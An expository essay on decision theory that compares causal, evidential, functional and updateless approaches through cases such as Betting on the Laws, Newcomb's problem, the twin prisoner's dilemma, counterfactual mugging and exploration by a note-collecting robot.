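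The miracles are also a problem for causal decision theory, which weights each outcome of an action by the probability that it would occur if the agent performed the action. In Ahmed's case Betting on the Laws, Alice must affirm or deny a deterministic law L. She cares only about speaking the truth, which is worth 1 to her, and she is 99% confident that L is true. Suppose L is true and she affirms it. The past and L imply that she affirms it, so if she had denied L with the same past, L would have been false and her denial correct. If L is true and she denies it, the same reasoning implies that she would also have been wrong if she had affirmed it.

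Suppose Alice thinks that she is equally likely to affirm or deny L, whether or not it is true, and that if L is false, it would be false whatever she said. The expected values are then

affirming: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495,

denying: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505.

Denying L scores 0.01 higher than affirming it, however likely she thinks she is to affirm it. Under causal decision theory with small miracles, she should therefore deny something she is almost certain of. Dorr treats this as a problem for the small-miracles account of counterfactuals, while Ahmed treats it as a problem for causal decision theory.

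### Changing the past by tiny amounts

Dorr holds that the laws of nature would have been the same, but gives up the claim that the distant past would have been exactly the same. If you had blinked, he thinks, the world would have been different all the way back, but only in microscopic details. This is compatible with most of what people say about history. For example, we may judge that if John had forgotten his breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months. That judgement depends on what John did on other mornings, not on the exact position of every atom.

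Lewis doubted that such nearly identical histories exist, because small differences tend to grow. Dorr answers that the best deterministic physical theories are continuous, so if the past is finite, a world that starts close enough to the actual initial state will stay as close to our history as we like, for as long as we like. The growth of small differences then supports his view, because histories that have been almost identical until now can soon diverge. If differences doubled every second, for example, two histories a metre apart now would have been less than a thousandth of a millimetre apart 20 seconds ago. When someone spins a roulette wheel, there is, for each number, a lawful history that closely matches ours until the spin and ends with the ball on that number. Dorr expects the same of firing neurons, which would be enough to allow a different action, such as a blink or a turn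 to the right.

Some suppositions need larger changes. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, it would have been on a different course for weeks or perhaps years, and astronomers would probably have seen it coming. Dorr suggests we could instead hold Earth's history roughly fixed and suppose that freak events kept the astronomers from noticing the comet.

Letting the past vary freely would lead to backtracking, which is reasoning from an action back to what must have caused it. In an example Dorr takes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, someone stands at a tenth-floor window above concrete. It seems true that if they had jumped, they would have died. But one can also argue that they would have jumped only if someone had put up a safety net, in which case they would have lived. If we backtracked about the note-reading robot, we would conclude that had it turned right, the notes would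 have been swapped and it would have got $10. Dorr's microscopic changes leave the notes in place, so turning right would have got it $5.

One might object that if the early universe would have been different had Emmy turned right, her turn must affect the early universe. Lewis faces a similar objection, because the miracle he posits happens shortly before the action. Defenders of both views must therefore deny that a later event causes an earlier one whenever the earlier one depends on it.

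Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, object that Dorr's account faces the same problem with claims about the past. In their case Betting on History, someone must affirm or deny H, the claim that the universe was once in a particular state. The evidence strongly supports H, and the person believes in determinism. If H is true and they affirm it, then on Dorr's account H would have been false if they had denied it. Alice's calculation applies again with H in place of L, so they should deny a claim they are almost sure of.

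Dorr had considered a similar case and found it less troubling than Frank's. In it, Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, imply that there is no glass of water on her lectern. Dorr accepts that if there had been a glass there, she would have been wrong. He argues that a physical description of the past that implied this would be far too complicated for anyone to state, whereas the laws are probably simple. Williamson and Sandgren say this may make the counterfactual sound less odd, but it doesn't make it rational to bet against one's own evidence.

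In *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, Holguín and Teitel argue that both sides of the dispute between miracles and altered pasts overlook how much the meaning of a counterfactual depends on context. If they are right, there may be no single answer to what would have been different.

### A bet about the distant past

In another of Ahmed's cases, Betting on the Past, the trouble comes from holding the past fixed. Suzie must either raise her hand, which commits her to bet 1, or lower it, which commits her to bet 2. Both bets concern the proposition P that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. The payoffs are as follows.

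| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true. If she lowers her hand, the past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. She can be sure of this before she chooses.

But nothing she does now can affect the world of 10 million BC. Whether P is true or false, bet 1 pays $9 more than bet 2. If she thinks that P is as likely as not, causal decision theory gives

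bet 1: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50,

bet 2: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −$4.50.

She should therefore take the bet she is certain to lose. Evidential decision theory uses Jeffrey's formula, which rates an action by its expected value given that one performs it. On this formula, bet 1 is worth −$1 and bet 2 is worth $1. Ahmed adds that a bookmaker could win a dollar from a hand-raiser every time, and that bet 1 amounts to a bet that the laws of nature will fail within five minutes.

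A defender might say that the $10 win and the $10 loss can't happen, so they don't belong in the table. Without them, bet 2 is clearly better. Ahmed replies that this gives up causal decision theory, which rates an action by what would happen if one performed it, even when one certainly won't. His argument also doesn't need strict determinism. Suppose the laws only make it 80% likely that a proposition Q about the past is true if Suzie lowers her hand, and 80% likely that Q is false if she raises it. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. Lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Raising her hand pays $2 more whether or not Q is true, but it loses 20 cents on average, while lowering it gains 20 cents.

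Dorr's view gives the right answer in Suzie's case. It implies that if she had raised her hand, the world of 10 million BC would have been very slightly different and P would have been false. A causal decision theorist who uses his counterfactuals therefore gets −$1 for bet 1 and $1 for bet 2, but would still go wrong in Betting on History.

Not everyone thinks the case needs a solution. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz agrees with Ahmed about Betting on the Laws but not about Betting on the Past. He objects to an informal version in which P is the proposition that the past will cause Suzie to lower her hand. P implies that she will lower it, so it isn't clear that whether P is true is outside her control. Ahmed's more careful wording is meant to avoid this problem by making P depend only on the state of the distant past.

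### Keeping both the past and the laws

Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) explains why causal decision theorists get into this difficulty. They want to hold fixed whatever the agent can't influence, including the distant past and the laws. But the past and the laws together imply the action, which the agent is supposed to control. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) outlines an account of counterfactuals on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different.

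Williamson and Sandgren also hold both fixed, and propose two ways to do so. The first allows impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things could not be. In the closest world where Alice acts differently, the past and the laws are the same as ours, although they imply that she doesn't act that way. A world is further from ours the more impossibilities it contains, so the closest one contains as few as possible. Alice would then be right to affirm L if it is true and to deny it if it is false. Affirming L is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01.

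Their second way uses only possible worlds. When scientists debate a law, they want to know whether our world obeys it, not whether some nearby world does. If Alice's bet is about the laws of the actual world, a miracle in another world can't change whether she wins.

Neither change helps Suzie. Both keep the truth of P fixed whatever she does, so bet 1 still pays more in each column. The second also leads to trouble in a case called Betting on Betting. You can take a bet that costs $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't, or you can decline and get nothing. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that they will take it calculates

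0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 100 = $78,

so they should take a bet that can only lose.

Williamson and Sandgren deal with these cases by adding their earlier theory, selective causal decision theory. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) argues that a counterfactual can be true but irrelevant to a decision. An agent who knows that an outcome would violate the actual laws should give it no weight, and adjust the other probabilities for that action so that they add up to 1. That leaves only the $1 loss for bet 1 and only the $1 win for bet 2, so Suzie takes bet 2. An agent who believes in determinism but doesn't know which outcomes it rules out ignores none of them, so in ordinary decisions the theory agrees with causal decision theory.

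The repair may not fully satisfy causal decision theorists. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that it always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the case that usually motivates their theory. Adam Elga raises a more general difficulty in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. He considers a wide range of theories that evaluate an option by supposing that the agent takes it, and argues that none of them can recommend both affirming the law in Betting on the Laws and taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the payoffs depend on the same law.

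### Newcomb's problem and the twins

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if they predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

Causal decision theorists take both boxes. The contents are already settled, so if the probability that the million is there is p, the expected values are

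one box: 1,000,000p,

both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Under evidential decision theory, the choice is evidence about the prediction, and the values are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000,

both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

With these prizes, taking only the opaque box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. People who take both boxes tend to leave with much less money. Sandgren and Williamson consider this irrelevant, because taking the other box too adds $1,000 whatever is in the opaque one.

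Conditioning on one's choice doesn't always favour taking one box. In Hoang's version, the predictor calculates a probability that Alice will take one box, and puts in the million with that probability. Suppose Alice thinks the predictor knows no more about her than she does, and that she has a 60% chance of taking one box. The opaque box then has a 60% chance of containing the million whichever choice she makes, so taking one box is worth an expected $600,000 and taking both is worth $601,000. If she thinks the predictor knows so much more that its prediction will almost certainly match her choice, taking one box is better.

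The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. Emmy and her twin run the same deterministic program on the same inputs in separate rooms, and neither can affect the other. Each can cooperate or defect, with these payoffs for Emmy.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Emmy cooperates | $3 | $0 |
| Emmy defects | $5 | $1 |

Whatever the twin does, Emmy gets more by defecting, so causal decision theorists defect. If she thinks the twin is equally likely to do either, she expects $1.50 from cooperating and $3 from defecting. But identical programs with identical inputs do the same thing, so she will get $3 if she cooperates and $1 if she defects, which are the values under evidential decision theory. The essay *Can you control the past?* argues that an agent with such a twin can, in a sense, instantly write on the twin's whiteboard light years away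 by writing on her own.

### Changing what the program returns

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2017 paper of that name, changes a mathematical fact. It treats a choice as the output of a decision function, which a computer or brain may evaluate in several places. The agent asks what would follow if that function had a different output. If f is the function and x is its input, the agent picks the a with the greatest value of

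E[V | do(f(x) = a)],

where V is the value of the outcome. Causal decision theorists intervene on the physical action, but here the intervention is on the function's output. In the graph, arrows run from f(x) to Emmy's action and also to her twin's action. If f returned "cooperate", both would cooperate.

The expected value is therefore $3 for cooperating and $1 for defecting. In Newcomb's problem, it is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, provided that the predictor's accuracy comes from working out what f returns. Evidential decision theory gives the same values, but the two theories disagree when the action is only a symptom of something. Suppose a gene causes a disease and also makes people enjoy smoking, which is itself harmless in this example. Smoking is worth $1,000 to someone, the disease would cost them $1,000,000, and 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers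 have the gene. The table gives each theory's values for the first and second option in each problem. For causal decision theory, it assumes a 50% chance that the million is in the box, that the twin cooperates and that the person has the gene.

| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box / both boxes | $500,000 / $501,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |
| Cooperate / defect | $1.50 / $3 | $3 / $1 | $3 / $1 |
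| Abstain / smoke | −$500,000 / −$499,000 | −$200,000 / −$799,000 | −$500,000 / −$499,000 |

Under functional decision theory, the person smokes, because the gene doesn't compute their decision function and so would be the same if the function's output were different.

The theory arguably gives the right answer in Suzie's case too. P is a claim about what the past and the laws imply. If her decision function returned "raise", the past and the laws would be the same, but they would imply that she raises her hand, so P would be false and bet 1 would lose.

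### What follows from a false sum

It is hard to say what else would be different if the function had another output. Suppose that an agent's program adds 17 and 25, and takes one box if the total is even. The total is 42, so the program returns "one box". If it had returned "both boxes", the sum might have been 43, in which case a bank that adds the same two numbers would also get 43. Alternatively, 42 might have been odd, or only the program's last step might have come out differently. If we keep all the other truths of arithmetic, they imply that the program returns "one box". This contradicts the assumption that it returns "both boxes", and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

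Lewis's method doesn't help with this choice. He could limit a miracle by keeping history the same until shortly before the action, but a change to arithmetic can't be limited this way, because truths of arithmetic have no dates. On the orthodox account, a counterfactual is also automatically true if its antecedent is impossible, because no possible world could make it false. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson, who defends this account against recent objections, gives the example that "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be the same" are both true, since whales couldn't have been fish. But suppose the account is right and an agent's function returns "one box". Then it is true that the agent would get $1,000 if the function returned "both boxes", and also true that it would get $1,001,000 in that case, so the agent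 can't compare its options.

Impossible worlds would allow some of these counterfactuals to be false, but we would need a way to tell which impossible worlds are closest. Williamson and Sandgren use an example from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, in which a world where Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is closer to ours than a world where every statement is true. The comparison is plausible, but we can't use it to decide which part of the sum of 17 and 25 to change. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and Demski and Garrabrant list it among the open problems of decision theory.

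### Copies that don't quite match

The same gap makes it unclear how much an agent controls an imperfect copy. Suppose Emmy's twin has made the same choice as she did in 90% of earlier games. Evidential decision theory needs only this figure, provided she expects the pattern to continue:

cooperate: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = $2.70,

defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = $1.40.

Functional decision theory's advice also depends on why the choices match. If the twin runs Emmy's program on hardware that reverses one output in ten, cooperating is again worth $2.70 and defecting $1.40, so she should cooperate. If the twin runs an unrelated program that tends to agree with hers, the twin would do the same thing whatever her function returned, so she should defect.

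Many copies lie between these extremes. The twin might run a later version of Emmy's program with a few lines changed, or a different program that nearly always reaches the same result. To know what the twin would do if Emmy's function returned something else, we need a counterfactual about one mathematical function given a false claim about another. We can't get that counterfactual from the percentage of code or choices they share. Demski and Garrabrant observe that even if the twin runs an exact copy of Emmy's program, one might think she controls both copies or only one, depending on where one draws the boundary around her.

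In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical object evaluates. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the two calculators compute different functions. If people there use it the other way round, the calculators compute the same function in different notation. But whether Emmy's choice controls a machine's output shouldn't depend on how people read the machine's display.

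Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that functional decision theory also gives bad advice when it is clear what depends on what. In one example, someone knows that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he might never have existed. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so under the theory he should have children. Schwarz also imagines someone who can pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin. Under the theory, they should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone already being blackmailed.

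Some recent work tries to explain cooperation between similar agents without logical counterfactuals. The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' 2025 paper predict their own actions, and can use those predictions to help predict what others running similar algorithms will do. Meulemans and colleagues show that this allows forms of cooperation that agents separate from their environment can't achieve. Agents can also match to different degrees, because the match is expressed in probabilities. But conditioning still leaves the value of an action undefined if the agent is certain not to take it.

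### What each option holds fixed

In the robot's room, with the $10 on the left, all of these approaches except evidential decision theory imply that a right turn would have earned $5. Under evidential decision theory, a right turn either suggests that the notes were swapped or has no defined value. The other approaches give different answers from one another when a payoff depends on the laws, on the exact past or on another run of the agent's program.

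| What differs along with the action | What stays fixed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The laws, through a small miracle | The past until shortly before the action | Alice denies a law she is 99% sure of, and Suzie takes a bet she is certain to lose |
| The past, in microscopic details | The laws | In Betting on History, an agent denies a well-supported claim about the past |
| Only logical consistency, in an impossible world | The past and the laws | Suzie takes the losing bet unless she ignores outcomes she knows would break the laws |
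| Anything the action is evidence about | Only the agent's probabilities | The agent gives up harmless smoking, and can't evaluate an action with probability zero |
| The output of the decision function | Everything that doesn't depend on that output | Nobody has an accepted rule for what does depend on it, especially in imperfect copies |

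## Whether outcomes already ruled out should count

Besides asking what would happen if it acted differently, an agent can ask what would have happened if it had seen something else. Demski and Garrabrant call this an observation counterfactual. They describe a card game in which an agent loses money by ignoring such counterfactuals, even though it already knows what it saw.

Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants p to be small. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High. If he believes that the probability of High is q, his expected loss is

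q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q, so he does best by stating what he believes. He is in the next room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons. They play only once. Alice has four policies.

| Alice's policy | Loss if Low | Loss if High | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only a Low card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a High card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
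| Always show | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

If Alice never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and gives probability 1/2 that it is High, which costs her 25 cents. If she shows only Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High. Bob's probability p averages 1/2 under any policy, so Alice's expected loss is 25 cents plus the variance of p, and she loses least when p is the same whichever card she holds.

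Now suppose she sees that her card is Low. Showing it would cost her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents. But if she is the sort of player who shows a Low card, she would have lost a dollar with a High one. Under the best policy, she therefore pays 25 cents to avoid a larger loss in a course of events that she knows did not happen.

A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, provided the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls this theorem a cornerstone of decision theory. In the card game, however, Bob's belief depends on how Alice would respond to each card, so she can end up worse off for having looked.

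### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov had described a problem with the same structure in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again. You heard about the game only after the toss, so you could not have signed a contract binding you to pay.

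Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After tails, paying simply loses $100. Alice's choice has smaller stakes, since hiding her card costs 25 cents if it is Low and saves 75 cents if it is High.

Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay because they have seen tails and give heads a probability of zero. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki article, points out that the same agents would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the coin toss.

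Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) set out what became known as updateless decision theory, on which the agent pays. Dai treats the agent as a program that receives an input, consisting of everything it remembers and perceives, and returns an output. The agent works out how every course of events, including those its input rules out, would go if it returned each possible output for that input, and weights them by their original probabilities. In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100. If it pays, it ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it keeps $100 either way, so paying is again worth $4,950 more on average.

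A later version of the theory selects a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible courses of events E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy with the greatest value and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it receives. In the card game, f ranges over the four rows of the table, and Alice never shows her card.

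An agent that compares policies will still refuse to pay if it has already updated on tails, because it values "pay on tails" at −$100 and "refuse on tails" at $0. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) therefore uses the name "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection". It also describes functional decision theory, in its original form, as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. Updatelessness makes no difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the players observe nothing before they choose.

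An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches balls being drawn from an urn of five red and five white, and states the probability of red before each draw. The policy with the best average score starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after one red ball, as ordinary updating would. Updateless choice and ordinary updating disagree only when what happens in one course of events depends on what the agent would do in another.

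### Is it rational to pay?

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that agents that choose policies do at least as well as agents that condition on what they see. An agent choosing a policy can always pick the one that conditioning would produce, whereas an agent that conditions can't always imitate the best policy. But this comparison is of average results under the original probabilities, and among people who have seen tails, those who refuse to pay are $100 richer.

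Readers of Nesov's post tried to make paying feel natural. One asked people to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega told them they would get nothing because they would have refused to pay on tails. They would then wish they were the kind of person who pays. Another reader replied that the coin has in fact landed tails and there will be no second toss. A third described a neighbour who, while you are out, spends $100 buying you one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize, and picks the losing one. Several people thought you should repay him, but this may seem right because it also protects a friendship.

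The case for paying is easier to see when other agents can predict you. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a predictor can influence what you do by choosing which of its predictions to tell you. If you decide in advance how to respond to each announcement, you can choose responses that lead the predictor to favour the predictions you want to hear. An agent that reconsiders after every announcement can't do this. Similarly, Alice keeps her secret only because Bob can predict that she would hide either card.

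Schwarz accepts that such dispositions are profitable, but denies that this makes the resulting acts rational. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the chooser can see whether one of them contains the million. As in the original problem, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the one that may hold the million. Yet nearly everyone who takes only that box leaves with a million, and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz concludes that being irrational can be profitable.

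Defenders of updatelessness often say that refusing Omega is inconsistent, because the agent would have wanted to commit itself to paying. A commenter on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* objected that philosophers already have a consistent theory on which the agent refuses. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts that they will refuse on tails and plans accordingly, so they never abandon a plan. The reply was that this chooser, given the chance before the toss, would still turn themselves into someone who pays. The commenter then asked why needing such a commitment should count as a fault. That question is hard to answer without assuming that the earlier point of view has authority over the later one.

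*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating that authority as a separate consideration, something like cooperation with your past self. On this view, a person could pay Omega for the same sort of reason they keep a promise, without needing a new theory of what choosing the best action means. The advice stays the same, but someone who feels no obligation to their past self would have no reason to follow it.

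### Which probabilities to go back to

An updateless agent also has to settle which earlier probabilities to use. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises the question of where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. With Omega's prizes, paying is the better policy if the original probability of heads was more than 100/10,100, or about 1%. Someone who had measured the coin's spin as it left Omega's hand might have given heads a lower probability than that. If the toss was deterministic, the 0.5 reflects only someone's ignorance at some moment, and using the probability from just before the toss gives a different answer from using the one from just after the measurement.

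Going back further brings in other possibilities. One of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. (The reader who first did this calculation got 9/29, or about 0.31, by setting the payment at $1,000.)

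Dismissing No-mega once Omega is standing in front of you, though natural, is an update, and the theory was supposed to do without updates. Another reader answered that the agent doesn't have to treat the two beings as equally likely, because it can judge from the start that meeting Omega is more probable than meeting Omega while No-mega secretly watches. This preserves the advice to pay, but it depends on a particular set of original probabilities.

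Soto thinks this dependence matters most when updateless agents meet. An agent's original beliefs determine which information it allows to affect its later actions. Two agents with different beliefs might each adopt a tough bargaining policy that looked best at the outset, and then fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both.

### Observations that nobody foresaw

Alice can list her policies because she knows there are two cards. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and has no such list. Even ten yes-or-no observations can turn out in 1,024 ways, and with two actions available for each of those ways, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. A clever method might search through these without writing them all down. A worse difficulty, raised by Demski and Garrabrant, is that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation.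 In the standard Bayesian picture it can, because the agent's original probabilities cover all the possibilities. But a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities, and its earlier self had no view about what to do in them.

Suppose Alice turns over her card and finds a phone number, which no row of her table covers. She could ask what she would have planned if she had thought of this possibility earlier, but she would have to invent that plan using what she knows now.

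An agent can prepare for surprises in a limited way. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows there are possibilities it is unaware of. The agent assigns each action a probability of producing a surprising outcome, and it puts a single value, v\*, on learning something unforeseeable. This lets it decide whether to take an action that might surprise it. But it can't predict what observation would make it abandon its view of the world, so it can't plan a response to that observation. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* discusses 2021 work by Steele and Stefánsson, who propose that an agent's present beliefs should equal the beliefs it expects to have after becoming aware of more. This limits how the agent's beliefs should change on average, but it doesn't settle whether Alice should show Bob the phone number.

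### When the coin is a digit of pi

Agents also learn by calculating. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it were odd. Before calculating the digit, an agent might think that odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying looks good. Once it has calculated that the digit is even, it could gain from that policy only in a world where mathematics is different. An agent that pays anyway is logically updateless, because it follows the policy that looked best before it worked out the mathematical fact.

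*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a more powerful program to face Omega in its place. Deciding whether the program should pay if asked amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI takes the bet. The program it writes will then pay even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) adds that a good theory shouldn't make the program ignorant in general. If someone offers it an ordinary bet on the digit, it should calculate the digit and take the winning side.

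It is hard to say what the program would have done if the digit were different. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that the question has no answer if the program checks the digit for itself. If the digit is odd, a correct check can't show that it is even. Omega could imagine a program with a faulty check, but that would be a different program.

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, describes how an agent could exploit this. The agent calculates the digit and pays only if Omega's announcement contradicts its result. If the digit is even, Omega says so, and the agent refuses to pay and keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if told it was even. The simulated agent still calculates that the digit is odd, concludes it is in a simulation and pays, so the real agent gets $10,000.

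This plan fails if Omega also alters the simulated agent's calculation. But an agent might calculate the digit by several methods, some hard to recognise, and Omega would have to change them all. Each change would conflict with more of mathematics. Two agents that behave identically in the real world could then get different rewards because Omega altered all of one agent's calculation but missed part of the other's. Diffractor concludes that such problems are more about controlling the predictor's computation than about caring what happens in impossible worlds.

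On this account, an agent should first learn everything that the predictor will hold fixed, and only then choose a policy. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1, but only to agents that would pay $1 if it were 0. The agent may look at a second bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. A policy of always paying is worth 50 cents. A policy of paying only when the second bit is 1 is worth

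0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625.

Looking at the second bit helps as long as Omega keeps that bit fixed when it imagines the hidden bit having a different value. If Omega changes both bits, the agent should choose its policy before it looks.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why uncertainty about mathematical facts is harder to handle than uncertainty about coin flips. An agent that is uncertain only about coin flips can choose a simple policy at the start, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. If the agent also learns mathematics, its later selves are more capable than the one that chose the policy. The early agent can't hold a policy for every mathematical discovery, so it has to hand control to a more powerful reasoner that it doesn't understand and somehow keep that reasoner working on its behalf.

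Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers a partial remedy. It uses a logical inductor, a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes. The agent chooses a policy using the inductor's early probabilities and carries it out using later ones. Early on, the inductor has computed so little that the digit is still uncertain, but the agent may choose a bad policy for the same reason. If the inductor runs for longer before the choice, the agent makes fewer mistakes, but the inductor may already have determined the digit.

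A commenter on Soto's post proposed updating on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays after a coin toss but refuses after working out a digit of pi, so it never has a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that it would lose money in a world with many Omegas that ask about digits. Soto doubted that the line between calculating and observing is sharp, since philosophers such as W. V. Quine have argued that no clear boundary separates truths of logic from truths about the world. He also thought that other agents might gain an advantage by committing themselves before thinking things through, while this one was still calculating.

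## Learning the consequences of actions from a single history

Most of the approaches so far use reasoning to work out what an untaken action would lead to. An agent could also try the action and see what happens. Trying it today won't reveal what would have happened yesterday, but if the two situations are similar enough, the agent can use today's result as an estimate.

Suppose a robot visits a room every day and each time finds a $5 note on the left and a $10 note on the right. The robot wrongly believes that the right-hand note is worthless, so it turns left and gets $5, as it predicted. After 100 days it has $500, half of what it could have had, and every prediction it has tested has come true. It still believes that the right-hand note is worthless, because none of the 100 results has any bearing on that belief.

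If the robot has some doubt and plans ahead, it may discover the mistake. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the right-hand note is worth $10 and an 80% chance that it is worthless. It then expects $2 from turning right, $3 less than from turning left. But if it does find $10, it can collect an extra $5 every day from then on, so trying the right is worth an expected $1 for each later day. The robot should try it if more than three days remain after today. A false belief that turning right risks a large loss could prevent this. If the robot were 80% sure that turning right would cost it $10,000, it should experiment only if it expected more than 8,003 further days, or about 22 years.

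Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that never departs from its current policy because it holds a dogmatic belief of this kind, that any departure will lead to a catastrophically low reward. They contrast this with results by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on repeated games in which players see one another's moves and know their own payoffs. In those games, false beliefs about moves that nobody makes do little harm, because the same course of play could also have arisen among players who each responded as well as possible to the others' real strategies. This does not hold in general when players must also learn their rewards, as the robot does.

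### Exploring at random

One remedy is epsilon-exploration, which forces the agent to experiment by taking each action with at least some small probability, whatever it believes. If the robot turns right at random on 1% of days, it will find the $10 after 100 days on average. Demski and Garrabrant say that such an agent can eventually learn realistic counterfactuals if it plays similar games often enough and its hypotheses include the truth.

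The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore. If the robot knows that it explores only when a green lamp is on, it learns that the right-hand note is worth $10 when the lamp is on, but it can go on believing that the note is worthless when the lamp is off. Unpredictability also helps prevent spurious counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule much like the chicken rule, in which an agent that is too sure of what it will do does something else.

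However, an action nobody could have predicted may have different consequences from the same action as a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, you are applying for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone explores at random. The interviewer wants someone with too much integrity to steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read your source code. Suppose the job pays $100 a night, there is $1,000 to steal, and your program has you steal at random on one night in a thousand. The interviewer may be unable to predict the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly, so you get the job. You will observe that honest nights pay $100 and the night of the theft paid $1,100. If you conclude that you should steal every night, the interviewer will see this in your code and you won't get the job.

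The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee the agent's usual choice but not its random departures from it.

| Agent's usual choice | Payoff when it takes one box | Payoff when it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

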